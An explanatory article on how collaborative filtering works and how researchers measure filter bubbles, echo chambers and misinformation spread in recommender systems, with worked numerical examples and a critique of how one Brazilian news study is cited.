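# Measuring echo chambers in collaborative filtering, and testing whether it spreads misinformation among like-minded users

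## How collaborative filtering works and what is meant by an echo chamber

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for each person from a large catalogue of films, products, songs, news stories or posts. Such systems use feedback, which *Recommendation with Generative Models* (Deldjoo, He and colleagues, 2024) divides into explicit signals such as star ratings and implicit ones such as views and clicks. Collaborative filtering, one of the two classic ways of using that feedback, predicts what a person will like from the recorded behaviour of many people, without looking at the content of the items. The other, content-based filtering, compares the properties of new items with those of items the person liked before.

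Collaborative filtering recommends to each person what similar people chose. People have long suspected that this might isolate like-minded users from others and, if some of them have picked up false stories, spread those stories through the group. Some writers cite a 2020 study by Lunardi and colleagues as proof that this happens, but the finding in its abstract is narrower. To judge the suspicion, we need to understand the method's arithmetic first and then define "echo chamber" carefully, because researchers use the term in several senses.

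### The interaction matrix and the interaction graph

Collaborative filtering starts with an interaction matrix, a table with one row per user and one column per item. A cell records what the user did with the item, such as a rating from one to five, or a 1 for a click, purchase or share. Most cells are empty because no one interacts with more than a small fraction of a large catalogue.

An empty cell is ambiguous. Hahsler (2022), in *recommenderlab*, a guide to a software package for recommender research, gives the example of a supermarket, which can record what a customer bought but not why the customer left the rest. The customer may dislike a product, not need it today, or never have heard of it, and the product is worth recommending only in the last case. A 1 is less ambiguous, but in news data a person who opens a hoax to laugh at it leaves the same 1 as a person who believes it.

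The calculations use an invented example in which six users have each chosen three of eight news items. Items a to g are true and x is false.

| User | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | | | | | |
| u2 | 1 | 1 | | | | | | 1 |
| u3 | 1 | | 1 | | | | | 1 |
| u4 | | | | 1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| u5 | | | 1 | 1 | 1 | | | |
| u6 | | | | | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

One can also draw these records as a network, called the interaction graph, with a point for each user and each item, and a line between a user and every item they chose. Lines run only between users and items, which makes the graph "bipartite". Wang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *Understanding the Information Cocoon*, build such a graph from clicks on news sites, where readers have no list of friends or followers to show who is close to whom. In the example, u1, u2 and u3 are connected through a, b, c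 and x, while u4, u5 and u6 are connected through d, e and f. Only u5, who chose c as well as d and e, connects the two clusters. Neither the matrix nor the graph records that x is false.

### User-based nearest neighbours

User-based nearest neighbours is among the oldest forms of collaborative filtering, and it imitates word of mouth. The program measures how similar each other user is to the person in question, keeps the most similar ones as that person's neighbours, and scores each new item by adding up the similarities of the neighbours who chose it. *Collaborative Filtering with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) gives this plain sum for data without ratings:

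score(u, i) = Σ w(u, v), summed over the neighbours v of u who chose item i

Here w(u, v) is the similarity between users u and v. For star ratings the usual formula is more elaborate. Ekstrand and Konstan (2019), in *Recommender Systems Notation*, write it as the user's own average rating plus a weighted average of how far each neighbour's rating of the item lies above or below that neighbour's average:

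score(u, i) = r̄(u) + Σ w(u, v) · (r(v, i) − r̄(v)) / Σ |w(u, v)|

That correction matters when some people give four stars to everything. It is useless for data made only of ones, because every user's average is then 1, every deviation is 0, and every item scores 1. So the example has to use the plain sum.

It also needs a measure of similarity. Hahsler recommends the Jaccard index for data of this kind, because it counts only matching choices and ignores items that neither person chose:

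w(u, v) = items in both histories / items in either history

For u1, with everyone else admitted as a neighbour, the similarities are these.

| Other user | Shared with u1 | In either history | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| u2 | a, b | a, b, c, x | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| u3 | a, c | a, b, c, x | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| u4 | none | a, b, c, d, e, f | 0 |
| u5 | c | a, b, c, d, e | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| u6 | none | a, b, c, e, f, g | 0 |

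Items d, e, f, g and x are new to u1. Both u2 and u3 chose x, so x scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. Items d and e each score 0.2, all of it from u5, and items f and g score 0. With ties broken alphabetically, the ranking is x, d, e, f, g, so u1's first recommendation is x, the false item.

Item x ranked first for u1 because the two people most like u1 had both chosen it. Its falsehood did not affect the scores, which would be the same if x were the best-sourced of the eight stories. If the false item had been g, which only u6 chose, u1's score for it would have been 0. Whether the method favours false items therefore depends on who chose them and how those people's other choices overlap with everyone else's, which varies by dataset.

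Small settings also affect what collaborative filtering recommends. In *On the challenges of studying bias in Recommender Systems*, Daniil, Slokom and colleagues (2024) tested five versions of user-based nearest neighbours for popularity bias, the tendency to recommend popular items more often than their popularity warrants. They used five sets of invented ratings, assigned to real records of who had rated which books. Raising the minimum number of neighbours who must have rated an item before the program scores it from one to two increased the bias in all five datasets and on every measure. In the dataset where everyone disliked popular items, bias appeared only when the program included neighbours whose tastes were opposite to the user's. Two standard software packages, LensKit and Cornac, differ by default on whether to include such neighbours. The invented ratings were deliberately extreme,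 so the effects in ordinary data may be smaller, but two studies that both report on "user-based nearest neighbours" may have tested rather different methods.

In the running example, if the program counts only neighbours with some similarity to u1 and requires a minimum of two who chose an item, it can recommend only x. Both u2 and u3 chose x, but u5 is the only one of these neighbours who chose d or e.

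### Item-based nearest neighbours and matrix factorisation

Item-based nearest neighbours turns the table on its side. Two items count as similar when the same people chose both, and a new item scores highly when it is similar to items already in the user's history:

score(u, i) = Σ w(i, j), summed over the items j that u has chosen

The similarity w(i, j) can again be the Jaccard index, now over the sets of users who chose each item. Three people chose a (u1, u2, u3) and two chose x (u2, u3), so the similarity between a and x is 2/3. Between b and x it is 1/3, and between c and x it is 1/4. For u1, who chose a, b and c, item x scores 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 1.25. Item d comes second with 0.25, all from its similarity to c. Hahsler explains that a site can compute the item similarities in advance and keep only the strongest few for each item, so the method takes much less computation to run than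 the user-based one. Amazon used the item-based method at large scale.

Matrix factorisation does without explicit neighbours. It assigns each user and each item a short list of learned numbers, called features, and predicts liking from how well the two lists match. In Ekstrand and Konstan's notation, with the user lists stacked up in a matrix P and the item lists in a matrix Q,

R ≈ PQᵀ, so that score(u, i) = p(u) · q(i) = Σ p(u, f) · q(i, f), summed over the features f

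Training adjusts the numbers until the products are as close as possible to the recorded cells of R. Because there are far fewer features than items, the fit cannot reproduce every cell, and the cells it overestimates become the recommendations. Nobody decides what a feature stands for. In practice, people with overlapping histories end up with similar numbers, so these recommendations also depend on like-mindedness, though less visibly.

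The simplest version treats blanks as zeros and uses singular value decomposition, which finds the closest fit to the matrix with a fixed number of features. With two features, u1's score in the example is about 0.65 for x and 0.09 for d. All three algorithms rank the false item first by a wide margin.

Newer methods have not made these older ones irrelevant. Matrix factorisation became the de facto standard after the Netflix prize, a film-prediction contest that ran from 2006 to 2009. In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues (2019) re-tested neural recommenders published at leading conferences between 2015 and 2018 against carefully tuned simple methods, fitting some 41,000 models. The simple methods often performed better. Neural collaborative filtering, the method against which most later neural work was compared,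 did worse than nearest neighbours on every measure in one of two datasets. In the other, it beat nearest neighbours but not the better non-neural learning methods. Some neural methods were real advances, including one based on a variational autoencoder, a network that learns a compressed version of each user's history. The input has also changed less than the models. Deldjoo and colleagues describe a family of generative recommenders that learn from the same user-item records as the older algorithms.

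### Random and most-popular recommendation

An algorithm's score means little on its own, so researchers usually compare it with the scores of two simple baselines. Random recommendation draws from the items a user has not yet chosen. Most-popular recommendation ranks items by the share of users who chose them and offers each user the top items they have not yet chosen.

| New item for u1 | User-based | Item-based | Matrix factorisation | Most popular |
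|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 2 of 6 |
| e | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 3 of 6 |
| f | 0 | 0 | −0.04 | 2 of 6 |
| g | 0 | 0 | −0.03 | 1 of 6 |
| x | 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.65 | 2 of 6 |

Most-popular recommendation gives u1 item e, which is true, while a random draw gives the false item x one time in five. The comparison shows the effect of personalisation, which for u1 replaces a widely read true item with a false one that is popular only among similar users. Most-popular recommendation is not a neutral baseline, however, because if a hoax were the most-read item on a site, it would recommend the hoax to every user who had not read it, and a personalised method might look harmless by comparison.

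### Filter bubble, echo chamber, polarisation, misinformation

The activist Eli Pariser introduced the term "filter bubble" and made it the title of a 2011 book. He used it to mean "a unique universe of information" that personalisation builds around each person, but the book also attached several worries to the term, including fewer chance discoveries, stronger confirmation bias and too much gossip. *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble* (Albert, Leysen and colleagues, 2026) coded 40 empirical studies and found that researchers used the term while measuring three different things: what the system recommends, what people click on, and what people come to prefer. A finding about one of these neither confirms nor refutes a finding about another. The simplest meaning, and the closest to what a recommender's output can show, is a narrowing of what the system shows to one user.

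In studies of recommenders, an echo chamber usually means a group of like-minded users who mostly see content the group already favours. Wang, Huang and Sang distinguish it from a filter bubble, which concerns an individual rather than a community. Albert and colleagues distinguish the two by cause, attributing echo chambers to people's own choices and filter bubbles mostly to the recommender. By that definition, "an echo chamber produced by collaborative filtering" is an awkward phrase, though many authors use it.

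Many authors do not separate the terms. Bruns (2019), in *Filter bubble*, objects that empirical researchers have had to invent their own definitions, so one team's clear evidence may concern something another team never looked for. Most of the studies that Hartmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* found echo chambers, but others did not. They attribute much of this disagreement to differences in how each team measured echo chambers.

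Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, defines an echo chamber as a community that teaches its members to distrust outsiders, which requires more than like-mindedness. Nguyen uses "epistemic bubble" for a network that leaves out relevant voices, perhaps by accident, and counts the filter bubble as one kind. People in a bubble can accept outside information once they encounter it, whereas members of an echo chamber have reasons ready for dismissing it. They may even expect the objection, so that hearing it confirms what the group's leaders predicted. If Nguyen is right, recommending more varied items might fix a bubble but have no effect on an echo chamber, or make it worse. An interaction matrix records users' choices but not whom they trust, so a study that uses only such data cannot detect an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense and can at most find conditions in which one might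 develop.

Polarisation is division in people's opinions, or hostility between camps. It should be distinguished from division in what people see, though the two are easily confused. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an echo chamber partly by how close a user's beliefs are to those of the people they are connected to. Its polarisation index adds up the distances in belief between connected users. Suppose two camps hold opposite views, everyone within each camp holds the same view, and no links connect the camps. Every user meets the belief condition for an echo chamber, yet the polarisation index is zero because no connected users disagree. The survey also requires a network to be fragmented before calling it polarised, but the index alone would wrongly suggest that these camps are not polarised.

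Misinformation is false or misleading content. Researchers label it either claim by claim, using fact-checkers' verdicts, or source by source, using ratings of publishers' credibility. Labeling by source takes less work but is less precise, since an unreliable site also publishes true stories. The definition does not depend on who believes the content or how it spreads, so a false item can reach every cluster in a graph, and an echo chamber can form around accurate reports about one football club.

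### Five claims inside one worry

The popular worry is that personalisation limits what people encounter, and that this leads to polarisation, radicalisation and a fragmented public. AlgoSoc's *Filter bubbles* (2025), a short reference entry, describes this worry and says there is empirical evidence against it. Applied to collaborative filtering and false content, this single story combines at least five claims.

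1. Lists narrow: the items recommended to one person are more alike than they would be under a simpler method, or grow more alike over time.
2. Users separate: people's choices come to overlap more within groups and less between them.
3. False items are over-recommended: they make up a larger share of the recommendations than of some reference, such as the catalogue or the person's own history.
4. False items stay within groups: they pass between similar users more readily than between dissimilar ones.
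5. Opinions change: people come to believe different things, or to think worse of the other side, because of what the system recommended.

Each of these can hold without the others. If a site shows everyone the same ten crime stories, the lists are narrow but the users have not separated. If a site recommends one viral hoax to all its readers, it over-recommends a false item, but the item does not stay within a group. A false item that circulates in one small cluster stays within its group, but may still be rarer in the recommendations than in the catalogue. In the running example, recommending x to u1 would keep the false item inside the cluster that already has it. But one recommendation to one user doesn't show how often false items are recommended overall, and the matrix doesn't record what u1 would think of the story.

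Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, make the same kind of separation for recommenders in general. They distinguish what people engage with, what the system shows them and what they think, with a causal link from each to the next and from thinking back to engagement. Researchers have found some evidence for every link, though the effects are mostly small or depend on the setting. But studies measured the three things differently, so their combined results do not demonstrate the whole loop. The algorithm directly controls only the link from engagement to what the system shows. The link from what the system shows to what people think depends on human psychology, and testing it requires measuring people's beliefs, for instance by survey, because click records do not include them.

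## Measuring how similar the recommended items are

The claim about narrow lists is the easiest of the five to test, because testing it requires only the recommended lists and some description of their items. Lunardi, Machado and colleagues (2020) tested it on Brazilian political news in *A metric for Filter Bubble measurement in recommender algorithms*. At least one later paper cites their study as evidence for much more than narrow lists.

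### A feed of Brazilian political news

Lunardi and colleagues built a prototype that recommended news stories in a feed. They tested how far particular algorithms create filter bubbles, which they define as a user receiving less diverse content, and whether diversifying the recommendations reduces the effect. They measured the bubble with a new metric based on how homogeneous the recommended items are. They also studied users' exposure to fake news about the 2018 presidential election and how users interacted with it.

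Lunardi later reused the data in a paper with Alfonso Toledo and Alfonso Reguera. *A Controlled Study of Relevance–Diversity Trade-offs in News Recommendation with Embeddings* (Alfonso Toledo, Alfonso Reguera and Lunardi, 2026) reports 298 active users, 1,938 articles in Portuguese and 12,363 ratings, each either positive or negative. That is about 41 ratings per person, which fills 2% of the interaction matrix. The ratings date from May to September 2019, the year after the election, so they cannot show what people read or liked during the campaign.

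The best performer in Lunardi and colleagues' 2020 study was item-based nearest neighbours followed by a diversification step called maximal marginal relevance. It did "slightly better" at exposing users to less homogeneous content and had a lower index of likes on fake news. The researchers credit diversification with reducing both the homogeneity of the recommendations and users' interaction with fake content.

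Likes on fake stories can fall because users see fewer such stories or because they like a smaller share of the ones they see. If a feed contains half as many fake stories and users like the same proportion of them, likes halve even though nobody has become more sceptical. To tell which happened, we need to divide each user's likes by the number of fake stories they saw.

The items people receive and the items they pick can also differ in variety. Lunardi's doctoral thesis, *Diversificação multi-atributo para diminuir o efeito “bolha de filtro”* (2021), tested a diversification method based on several attributes of each article, giving one group of users diversified recommendations and another conventional ones. Diversification lowered homogeneity in every case, but only among the items delivered, before any interaction. A varied feed does little for a reader who opens only the familiar stories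 in it, so *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) records both the list recommended to each user in each period and the items the user selected from it. It proposes a measure that accounts for these selections as well as the diversity of the list.

### How a later paper cites the study

*Agent-Based Exploration of Recommendation Systems in Misinformation Propagation* (Jakobsen, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2025) simulated the spread of false items on an invented social network. Its literature review credits Lunardi and colleagues (2020) with a metric that quantifies echo chambers, and with demonstrating that certain collaborative filtering algorithms can "propagate misinformation among like-minded users". The design of the 2020 study could support only part of this description.

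The metric scores a set of recommended items, but an echo chamber is a property of a group. A user whose tastes nobody else shares could have a very homogeneous feed and belong to no group. Researchers in this field often conflate the two. For example, *Understanding Echo Chambers in Recommender Systems* (Hassani Saissi, Idrissi and Zellou, 2025), a review of 56 studies, introduces the echo chamber as "also known as filter bubble" and then defines it as users with similar beliefs interacting mainly with each other.

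The part about misinformation has a firmer basis. Researchers can use a live feed with labelled fake stories to measure which algorithms show users more of them and which collect more likes on them. But Lunardi and colleagues emphasise a reduction, and the system that achieved it was itself a form of collaborative filtering with a diversifier added.

"Among like-minded users" is the part of the claim that goes furthest beyond the reported results. Lunardi and colleagues report a comparison of feeds and of likes. To support this part of the claim, a researcher would have to measure how alike the users are, follow each fake story from the people who liked it to the people who received it as a result, and check whether it reached similar users more readily than dissimilar ones. The ratings carry timestamps, so someone with the fake-news labels could attempt this.

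User-based nearest neighbours passes all items, true or false, between similar users by construction, so in a weak sense the claim that it spreads misinformation among like-minded users needs no experiment. An experiment would have to show that false items spread this way more than true ones, or more than they would under another algorithm. Jakobsen and colleagues made the second comparison in a simulation, where item-based collaborative filtering spread less misinformation than random recommendation.

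### Intra-list similarity and category entropy

The usual way to score the homogeneity of a list is intra-list similarity, the average similarity over all pairs of items in it. For a list L of N items,

ILS(L) = Σ sim(i, j) / (N(N − 1)/2), summed over all pairs of items i, j in L

Alfonso Toledo and colleagues use this score on the Brazilian data, measuring the similarity of each pair of items by cosine. For items described by yes-or-no attributes, the cosine is the number of attributes the two items share, divided by the square root of the product of their attribute counts. This similarity is based on what the items are about, whereas item-based nearest neighbours compares items by who chose them.

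Suppose that each of the five items that u1 has not yet chosen in the running example has two topics.

| Item | Topics | Item-based score for u1 |
|---|---|---|
| x (false) | elections, courts | 1.25 |
| d | elections, courts | 0.25 |
| e | elections, economy | 0.2 |
| f | economy, health | 0 |
| g | courts, schools | 0 |

Each item has two topics, so the cosine between two items is the number of topics they share divided by two. The three highest-scoring items are x, d and e. Items x and d share both topics, so their similarity is 1. Items x and e share one topic, as do d and e, so each of those pairs has a similarity of 0.5. The intra-list similarity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.67.

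u1's list scores 0.67, which is high compared with unpersonalised lists. Random lists of three from the same five items average 0.35, and a most-popular list, with ties broken alphabetically, would contain e, d and f and score 0.33. Personalisation has therefore roughly doubled the similarity of the items in u1's list.

Category entropy leaves out the pairs and measures how evenly a list is spread over categories:

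H = −Σ p(c) · log₂ p(c), summed over the categories c

Here p(c) is the share of the list that falls in category c. Entropy is 0 when everything falls in one category and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of categories, when the list is spread evenly over all of them. If each item counts half towards each of its topics, the list x, d, e is 3/6 elections, 2/6 courts and 1/6 economy, and its entropy is 1.46 bits. An even spread over the five topics would give 2.32 bits.

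The two scores usually move in opposite directions, but entropy treats all categories as equally different, so a list split between elections and courts has the same entropy as one split between elections and football. Intra-list similarity can reflect that elections and courts are more closely related, if the descriptions capture it. Neither score depends on the order of the list, although people are less likely to look at items further down.

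### Re-ranking by maximal marginal relevance

Maximal marginal relevance, or MMR, dates from 1998, when its inventors used it to reorder documents in text retrieval. It leaves the recommender alone and works on its output. Starting from an empty list, it repeatedly adds the candidate with the largest value of

λ · score(u, i) − (1 − λ) · max sim(i, j), with the maximum taken over the items j already in the list

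The first term rewards items the recommender predicts the user will like. The second penalises an item for its resemblance to the closest item already on the list. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and setting it to 1 removes the penalty. Alfonso Toledo and colleagues set λ to 0.7.

For u1, the list starts empty, so no item incurs a penalty, and x goes in first because it has the highest score. The choice of the next item looks like this.

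| Candidate | 0.7 × score | 0.3 × similarity to x | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0.175 | 0.3 | −0.125 |
| e | 0.14 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| f | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| g | 0 | 0.15 | −0.15 |

Item f is chosen, and d, which was second before, drops to third among the four. The next round compares each remaining candidate with both x and f, and adds e. The list x, f, e has an intra-list similarity of 0.33, half the earlier figure, and an entropy of 1.92 bits. This list is more diverse but less relevant, since nothing in u1's history supported f.

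The false item is still in first place. MMR never displaces the item with the highest score, and neither term of its formula measures whether an item is true. So if diversification reduced likes on fake news in the Brazilian feed, it must have done so indirectly. The fake stories may have resembled each other, so that the first to enter a list helped keep out the rest. In a collection where the false stories covered many topics and the true ones were repetitive, the same procedure could recommend more false stories.

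The strength of the re-ranking also depends on the scale of the scores, because the formula subtracts a similarity from a predicted liking. If u1's scores were all ten times larger, d would keep second place with λ still at 0.7. Using the same λ for two algorithms may therefore diversify their recommendations by quite different amounts.

### How the description of items changes the score

Alfonso Toledo and colleagues tested the effect of changing only how the articles are described. They replayed the recorded ratings in the order readers gave them, produced lists of ten with user-based neighbours, item-based neighbours and matrix factorisation, and re-ranked each list by MMR. In one condition, they described each article by its 83 recorded attributes, made up of 16 topic indicators, two sentiment scores and 65 other yes-or-no attributes. In the other, they compressed these attributes into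 a shorter list of numbers using singular value decomposition, which the simplest form of matrix factorisation applies to users and items.

| Algorithm, with MMR | ILS, original attributes | ILS, compressed | Ranking quality, original | Ranking quality, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based neighbours | 0.143 | 0.162 | 0.684 | 0.721 |
| Item-based neighbours | 0.144 | 0.161 | 0.754 | 0.797 |
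| Matrix factorisation | 0.211 | 0.222 | 0.596 | 0.597 |

Ranking quality is normalised discounted cumulative gain, which gives more weight to liked articles near the top of the list and equals 1 for a perfect order. The compressed columns show results at the amount of compression that gave each algorithm its best ranking quality, which was 25 numbers per article for item-based neighbours. In that row, intra-list similarity rose by 12%, from 0.144 to 0.161, with the ratings, recommender and λ unchanged.

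The experiment cannot establish the team's conclusion that compression makes the lists more homogeneous. It uses the article descriptions in both the MMR penalty and the similarity score, so compressing them changed how similarity was measured as well as the lists. Alfonso Toledo and colleagues note that compressed descriptions produce higher cosine similarities on average. Suppose a list contains five articles about elections and five about courts. Its intra-list similarity is 0.44 if the description treats the two topics as unrelated, but 0.89 if the description gives them a similarity of 0.8.

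The ranking quality changed, so some of the lists, or at least their order, must have changed too. It is unclear how much of the 0.017 increase comes from different articles and how much from using a new description to measure similarity. Scoring both sets of lists with the same description would separate the two effects.

Less compression partly reversed the rise in similarity. With 52 numbers per article, item-based neighbours gave a similarity of 0.154 and kept nearly all of the gain in ranking quality, at 0.792. The lowest similarity with compression was 0.152, at 76 numbers per article, where ranking quality returned to 0.754. That similarity was still higher than with the original attributes.

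Comparisons within one column are safer because they use the same measure. On the original attributes, the lists from matrix factorisation scored about 50% higher for similarity than those from either neighbour method. That difference is much larger than the one between descriptions, although the scale of the predicted scores may explain part of it. The figures don't show whether collaborative filtering narrowed the range of news anyone saw, because every list had gone through MMR and the team gives no scores for lists without it, or for random or most-popular lists.

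### Variety and balance in music listening

A researcher can also compare recommendations with the user's own past choices. Godinot and Tarissan (2021), in *Measuring the effect of collaborative filtering on the diversity of users’ attention*, did this for music, using the listening records of 100,000 people, about 170,000 songs and the 1,000 most popular tags, such as "indie" or "hip-hop". They extended the interaction graph by a third layer, so that lines run from users to songs and from songs to tags, and then imagined a random walk through it. The walker starts at a user, moves to one of that user's songs with a probability proportional to the number of plays, and moves on to one of the song's tags with a probability proportional to the strength of the tag. The chance of ending at tag c is

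p(u → c) = Σ p(u → i) · p(i → c), summed over the songs i

In the paper's small example, a user has played one song ten times and another twice, so the walker moves to the first song with probability 5/6 and the second with probability 1/6. The first song leads to tag c1 with probability 1/3 and to c2 with probability 2/3. The second leads to c2 with probability 2/3 and to c3 with probability 1/3. The walk therefore ends at c1 with probability 5/18, at c2 with probability 12/18 and at c3 with probability 1/18.

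Godinot and Tarissan turn these probabilities into an effective number of tags:

D(α) = (Σ p(c)^α)^(1/(1 − α))

The setting α controls how much the common tags dominate the result. At α = 0 the formula gives the number of tags the user reaches, here 3, which measures variety. As α goes to infinity it becomes 1 divided by the largest share, here 1.5, which measures balance. At α = 2 it reflects both and gives 1.9. As α approaches 1 it becomes 2 raised to the power of the category entropy, so entropy belongs to the same family of measures.

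They then trained a matrix factorisation model and compared each person's diversity before and after adding its recommendations to their listening history. According to the 2023 journal version, even ten recommendations raised diversity at α = 2 for more than 89% of users. The average increase was small, always below 10 effective tags. It came mainly from people who had listened to little or had narrow tastes, while very active or wide-ranging listeners gained almost nothing.

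New tags accounted for most of the improvement. Among users whose diversity rose with 50 recommendations, the recommendations added an average of 322 new tags, but the spread across tags became only slightly more even. The outcome also depended on how the recommendations fitted the user's habits. One user who listened largely to hip-hop received mainly more hip-hop, which made their mix of music less balanced. Another, who listened mostly to progressive metal, received other kinds of metal and alternative music, which made their mix more diverse.

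These results count against the idea that collaborative filtering always narrows what people listen to, but the "after" record is partly an assumption. Nobody observed what people did with the recommendations, so the calculation assumes that each user plays as much recommended music as they had played before, with fewer plays for songs lower in the list. Because it only adds songs to a history, no recommender could reduce the number of tags. The findings about balance are more informative, since balance can rise or fall.

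Whether a study reports widening or narrowing may also depend on what it compares the recommended list with. A list can be broader than one person's past listening and still narrower than a random draw from the catalogue.

Averaging diversity over individual users can also hide how much their recommendations differ from each other. As the journal version points out, if a service recommended the same highly varied set of songs to everyone, each person's diversity would be high even though everyone heard the same songs. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024) therefore separates diversity within a user from diversity between users. By its definition, the filter bubble effect grows when people with different preferences increasingly consume different types of items, which scoring a single list cannot show.

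### Topic and viewpoint

Jakobsen and colleagues also cite the Brazilian study for the claim that personalisation can repeatedly expose users to similar viewpoints. But similar content is not the same as similar viewpoints. Suppose List A contains four articles about one pension reform, two in favour and two against, while List B contains one article each on pensions, schools, crime and trade, all taking the government's side.

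| | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| Intra-list similarity, by topic | 1 | 0 |
| Topic entropy | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Viewpoint entropy | 1 bit | 0 bits |

A reader of A would see both sides of an argument, but a reader of B would not. If similarity is measured by topic, however, A looks like a perfect filter bubble and B looks diverse. A diversifier that works on topics would therefore break up A and leave B as it is.

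The same problem affects corrections. Suppose that item d in the running example is a fact-check of the false item x. A fact-check covers the same events as the story it corrects, so it makes sense that d and x share both their topics. MMR then treats d as redundant and replaces it with a story about the economy and health. The list becomes more varied by both measures, but u1 gets x without the fact-check.

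*Same same but different* addresses the problem that people may know about a news topic but see only one view of it. It presents a method for finding content with a wider range of opinions on the same topic. The method did well in offline tests, but a user study showed that getting readers to accept this diversity was a separate problem.

In *Do not blame it on the algorithm*, Möller, Trilling and colleagues (2018) link the different values that diversity can serve to different criteria for a diverse news supply, including topic, tone and political leaning. They simulated recommendations from 21,973 articles in a Dutch broadsheet for 500 of its users, and found that every recommendation method they tried produced a rather diverse selection. However, the articles all came from one edited newspaper, so the result may not carry over to a platform where anyone can publish.

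Metrics that build in such a value are called normative. They compare the distribution of some property in the list, such as viewpoints or the people quoted, with a distribution that someone has chosen as the standard. A common tool for this is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions P and Q are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common:

JS(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q), where M is the average of P and Q

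If the standard is equal space for both sides, list A has a divergence of 0 and list B a divergence of 0.31. If the standard is instead the mix of published articles, and three quarters of those favour the government, list A has a divergence of 0.05 because it gives the opposition more than its share. The choice between equal and proportional space is editorial or political, and the metric only makes it explicit. Some versions of the metric also give more weight to items near the top of the list, which readers are more likely to see.

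Such metrics need more information than a topic label. In a doctoral thesis on diversity in news recommendation, Vrijenhoek examines how a metric's design affects its results, and treats the available data as a constraint on this kind of research. The 83 attributes in the Brazilian dataset include topics and sentiment, but sentiment is a poor proxy for viewpoint, since a supporter of a reform who fears its defeat may write a gloomy article about it.

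## Measuring how far users are separated into groups

Measuring whether users have divided into camps requires comparing them with each other, so group-level measures take a table or network of many users as input. Most also require someone to sort those users into groups. Researchers designed most of these measures for political arguments on Twitter, where people already link to each other by following and retweeting. Many authors use the term "structural polarisation" to mean separation in a network rather than in opinions.

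### Similarity within and between groups

The simplest approach compares the average Jaccard index over all pairs of users inside a group with the average over pairs from different groups. In the running example, u1, u2 and u3 form one group, and u4, u5 and u6 form the other.

| Pairs | Similarities | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Within u1–u3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Within u4–u6 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.40 |
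| Across the groups | 0.2 twice, 0 seven times | 0.04 |

The six pairs inside the groups average 0.45, which is 0.41 higher than the average for pairs across the groups. This gap would be 1 if the members of each group had identical histories and shared nothing with the other group, and about 0 if the grouping were unrelated to people's choices.

User u5 is the only connection between the two groups. Moving u5 into the first group lowers that group's average similarity from 0.50 to 0.32, raises the second group's from 0.40 to 0.50, and doubles the average across groups to 0.09. The gap between the within-group and across-group averages shrinks to 0.26. The second group now looks more close-knit, although nobody's choices have changed, because u4 and u6 resemble each other more than u5 and u6 do.

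Differences in activity can also look like differences in taste. If one person has read three stories and another has read the same three plus 27 more, their similarity is only 0.1.

Nearest-user similarity averages each user's similarity to the one or few users most like them, so it doesn't require assigning users to groups. It runs from 0 to 1. With one nearest user each, the average in the example is 0.50, whichever group u5 belongs to. A high score doesn't imply that users are divided, because if all six had chosen a, b and c, the score would be 1 with no separate groups. Comparing the score with the average similarity over all pairs of users, 0.21 in the example, helps show whether they are divided, since users in a divided population are much more similar to their nearest users than to users in general. *JECHO* (2026) uses Jaccard similarity to detect echo chambers in large networks,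 expanding each one from selected seeds.

### Variance of predicted ratings

Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella (2019), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, proposed a measure specifically for recommenders. Its input is the full table of ratings that matrix factorisation predicts, including those for items a user has never seen:

R = (1/d) · Σ σ²(j), summed over the d items

Here σ²(j) is the variance, across users, of the predicted rating for item j. The score is 0 when the system predicts the same rating from everyone. On a scale of one to five stars, it reaches 4 if the system predicts, for every item, one star from half the users and five stars from the other half. It can go higher if predictions fall outside the scale.

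The measure can be computed without assigning users to groups, but for the same reason it cannot show whether groups exist. Suppose four viewers rate three films, and each film gets five stars from two viewers and one star from the other two. If the same pairs of viewers agree on every film, there are two groups and the score is 4. If the pairs change from film to film, so that each viewer agrees with every other viewer exactly once, there are no groups, but the score is still 4.

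The polarisation score also depends heavily on the model's settings. Rastegarpanah and colleagues trained two versions of matrix factorisation on the same ratings of 1,000 films by 1,000 users. The versions differed in the number of features and in how strongly training penalised large values. Their typical errors were almost the same, at 0.87 and 0.90 stars, but their polarisation scores were 0.2 and 0.55. Because the users were the same, the higher score cannot be evidence that they were more divided.

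A small set of films accounted for much of the higher score. One was *Patch Adams*, whose recorded ratings peaked at two and four stars, while the model's predictions spread far beyond the recorded range. The team then added invented users, equal in number to 1% of the real users, with ratings chosen to reduce the score. The score fell from 0.55 to 0.29, while the error on known ratings rose only from 0.80 to 0.83. The top recommendation changed for 84% of users, so the extreme predictions had affected what people would see.

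### Random walk controversy

Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying Controversy on Social Media*, measured how likely people on one side of an argument are to come across prominent voices on the other. They build a network of the people discussing a topic, split it into two sides, X and Y, and mark the best-connected users on each side. A random walk then starts from a random user on a randomly chosen side, follows links at random, and stops at the first marked user it reaches. The score is

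RWC = P(X→X) · P(Y→Y) − P(X→Y) · P(Y→X)

where P(A→B) is the probability that a walk which ended on side B had started on side A. The score runs from −1 to 1. It is close to 1 when walks rarely cross, and close to 0 when crossing is about as likely as staying.

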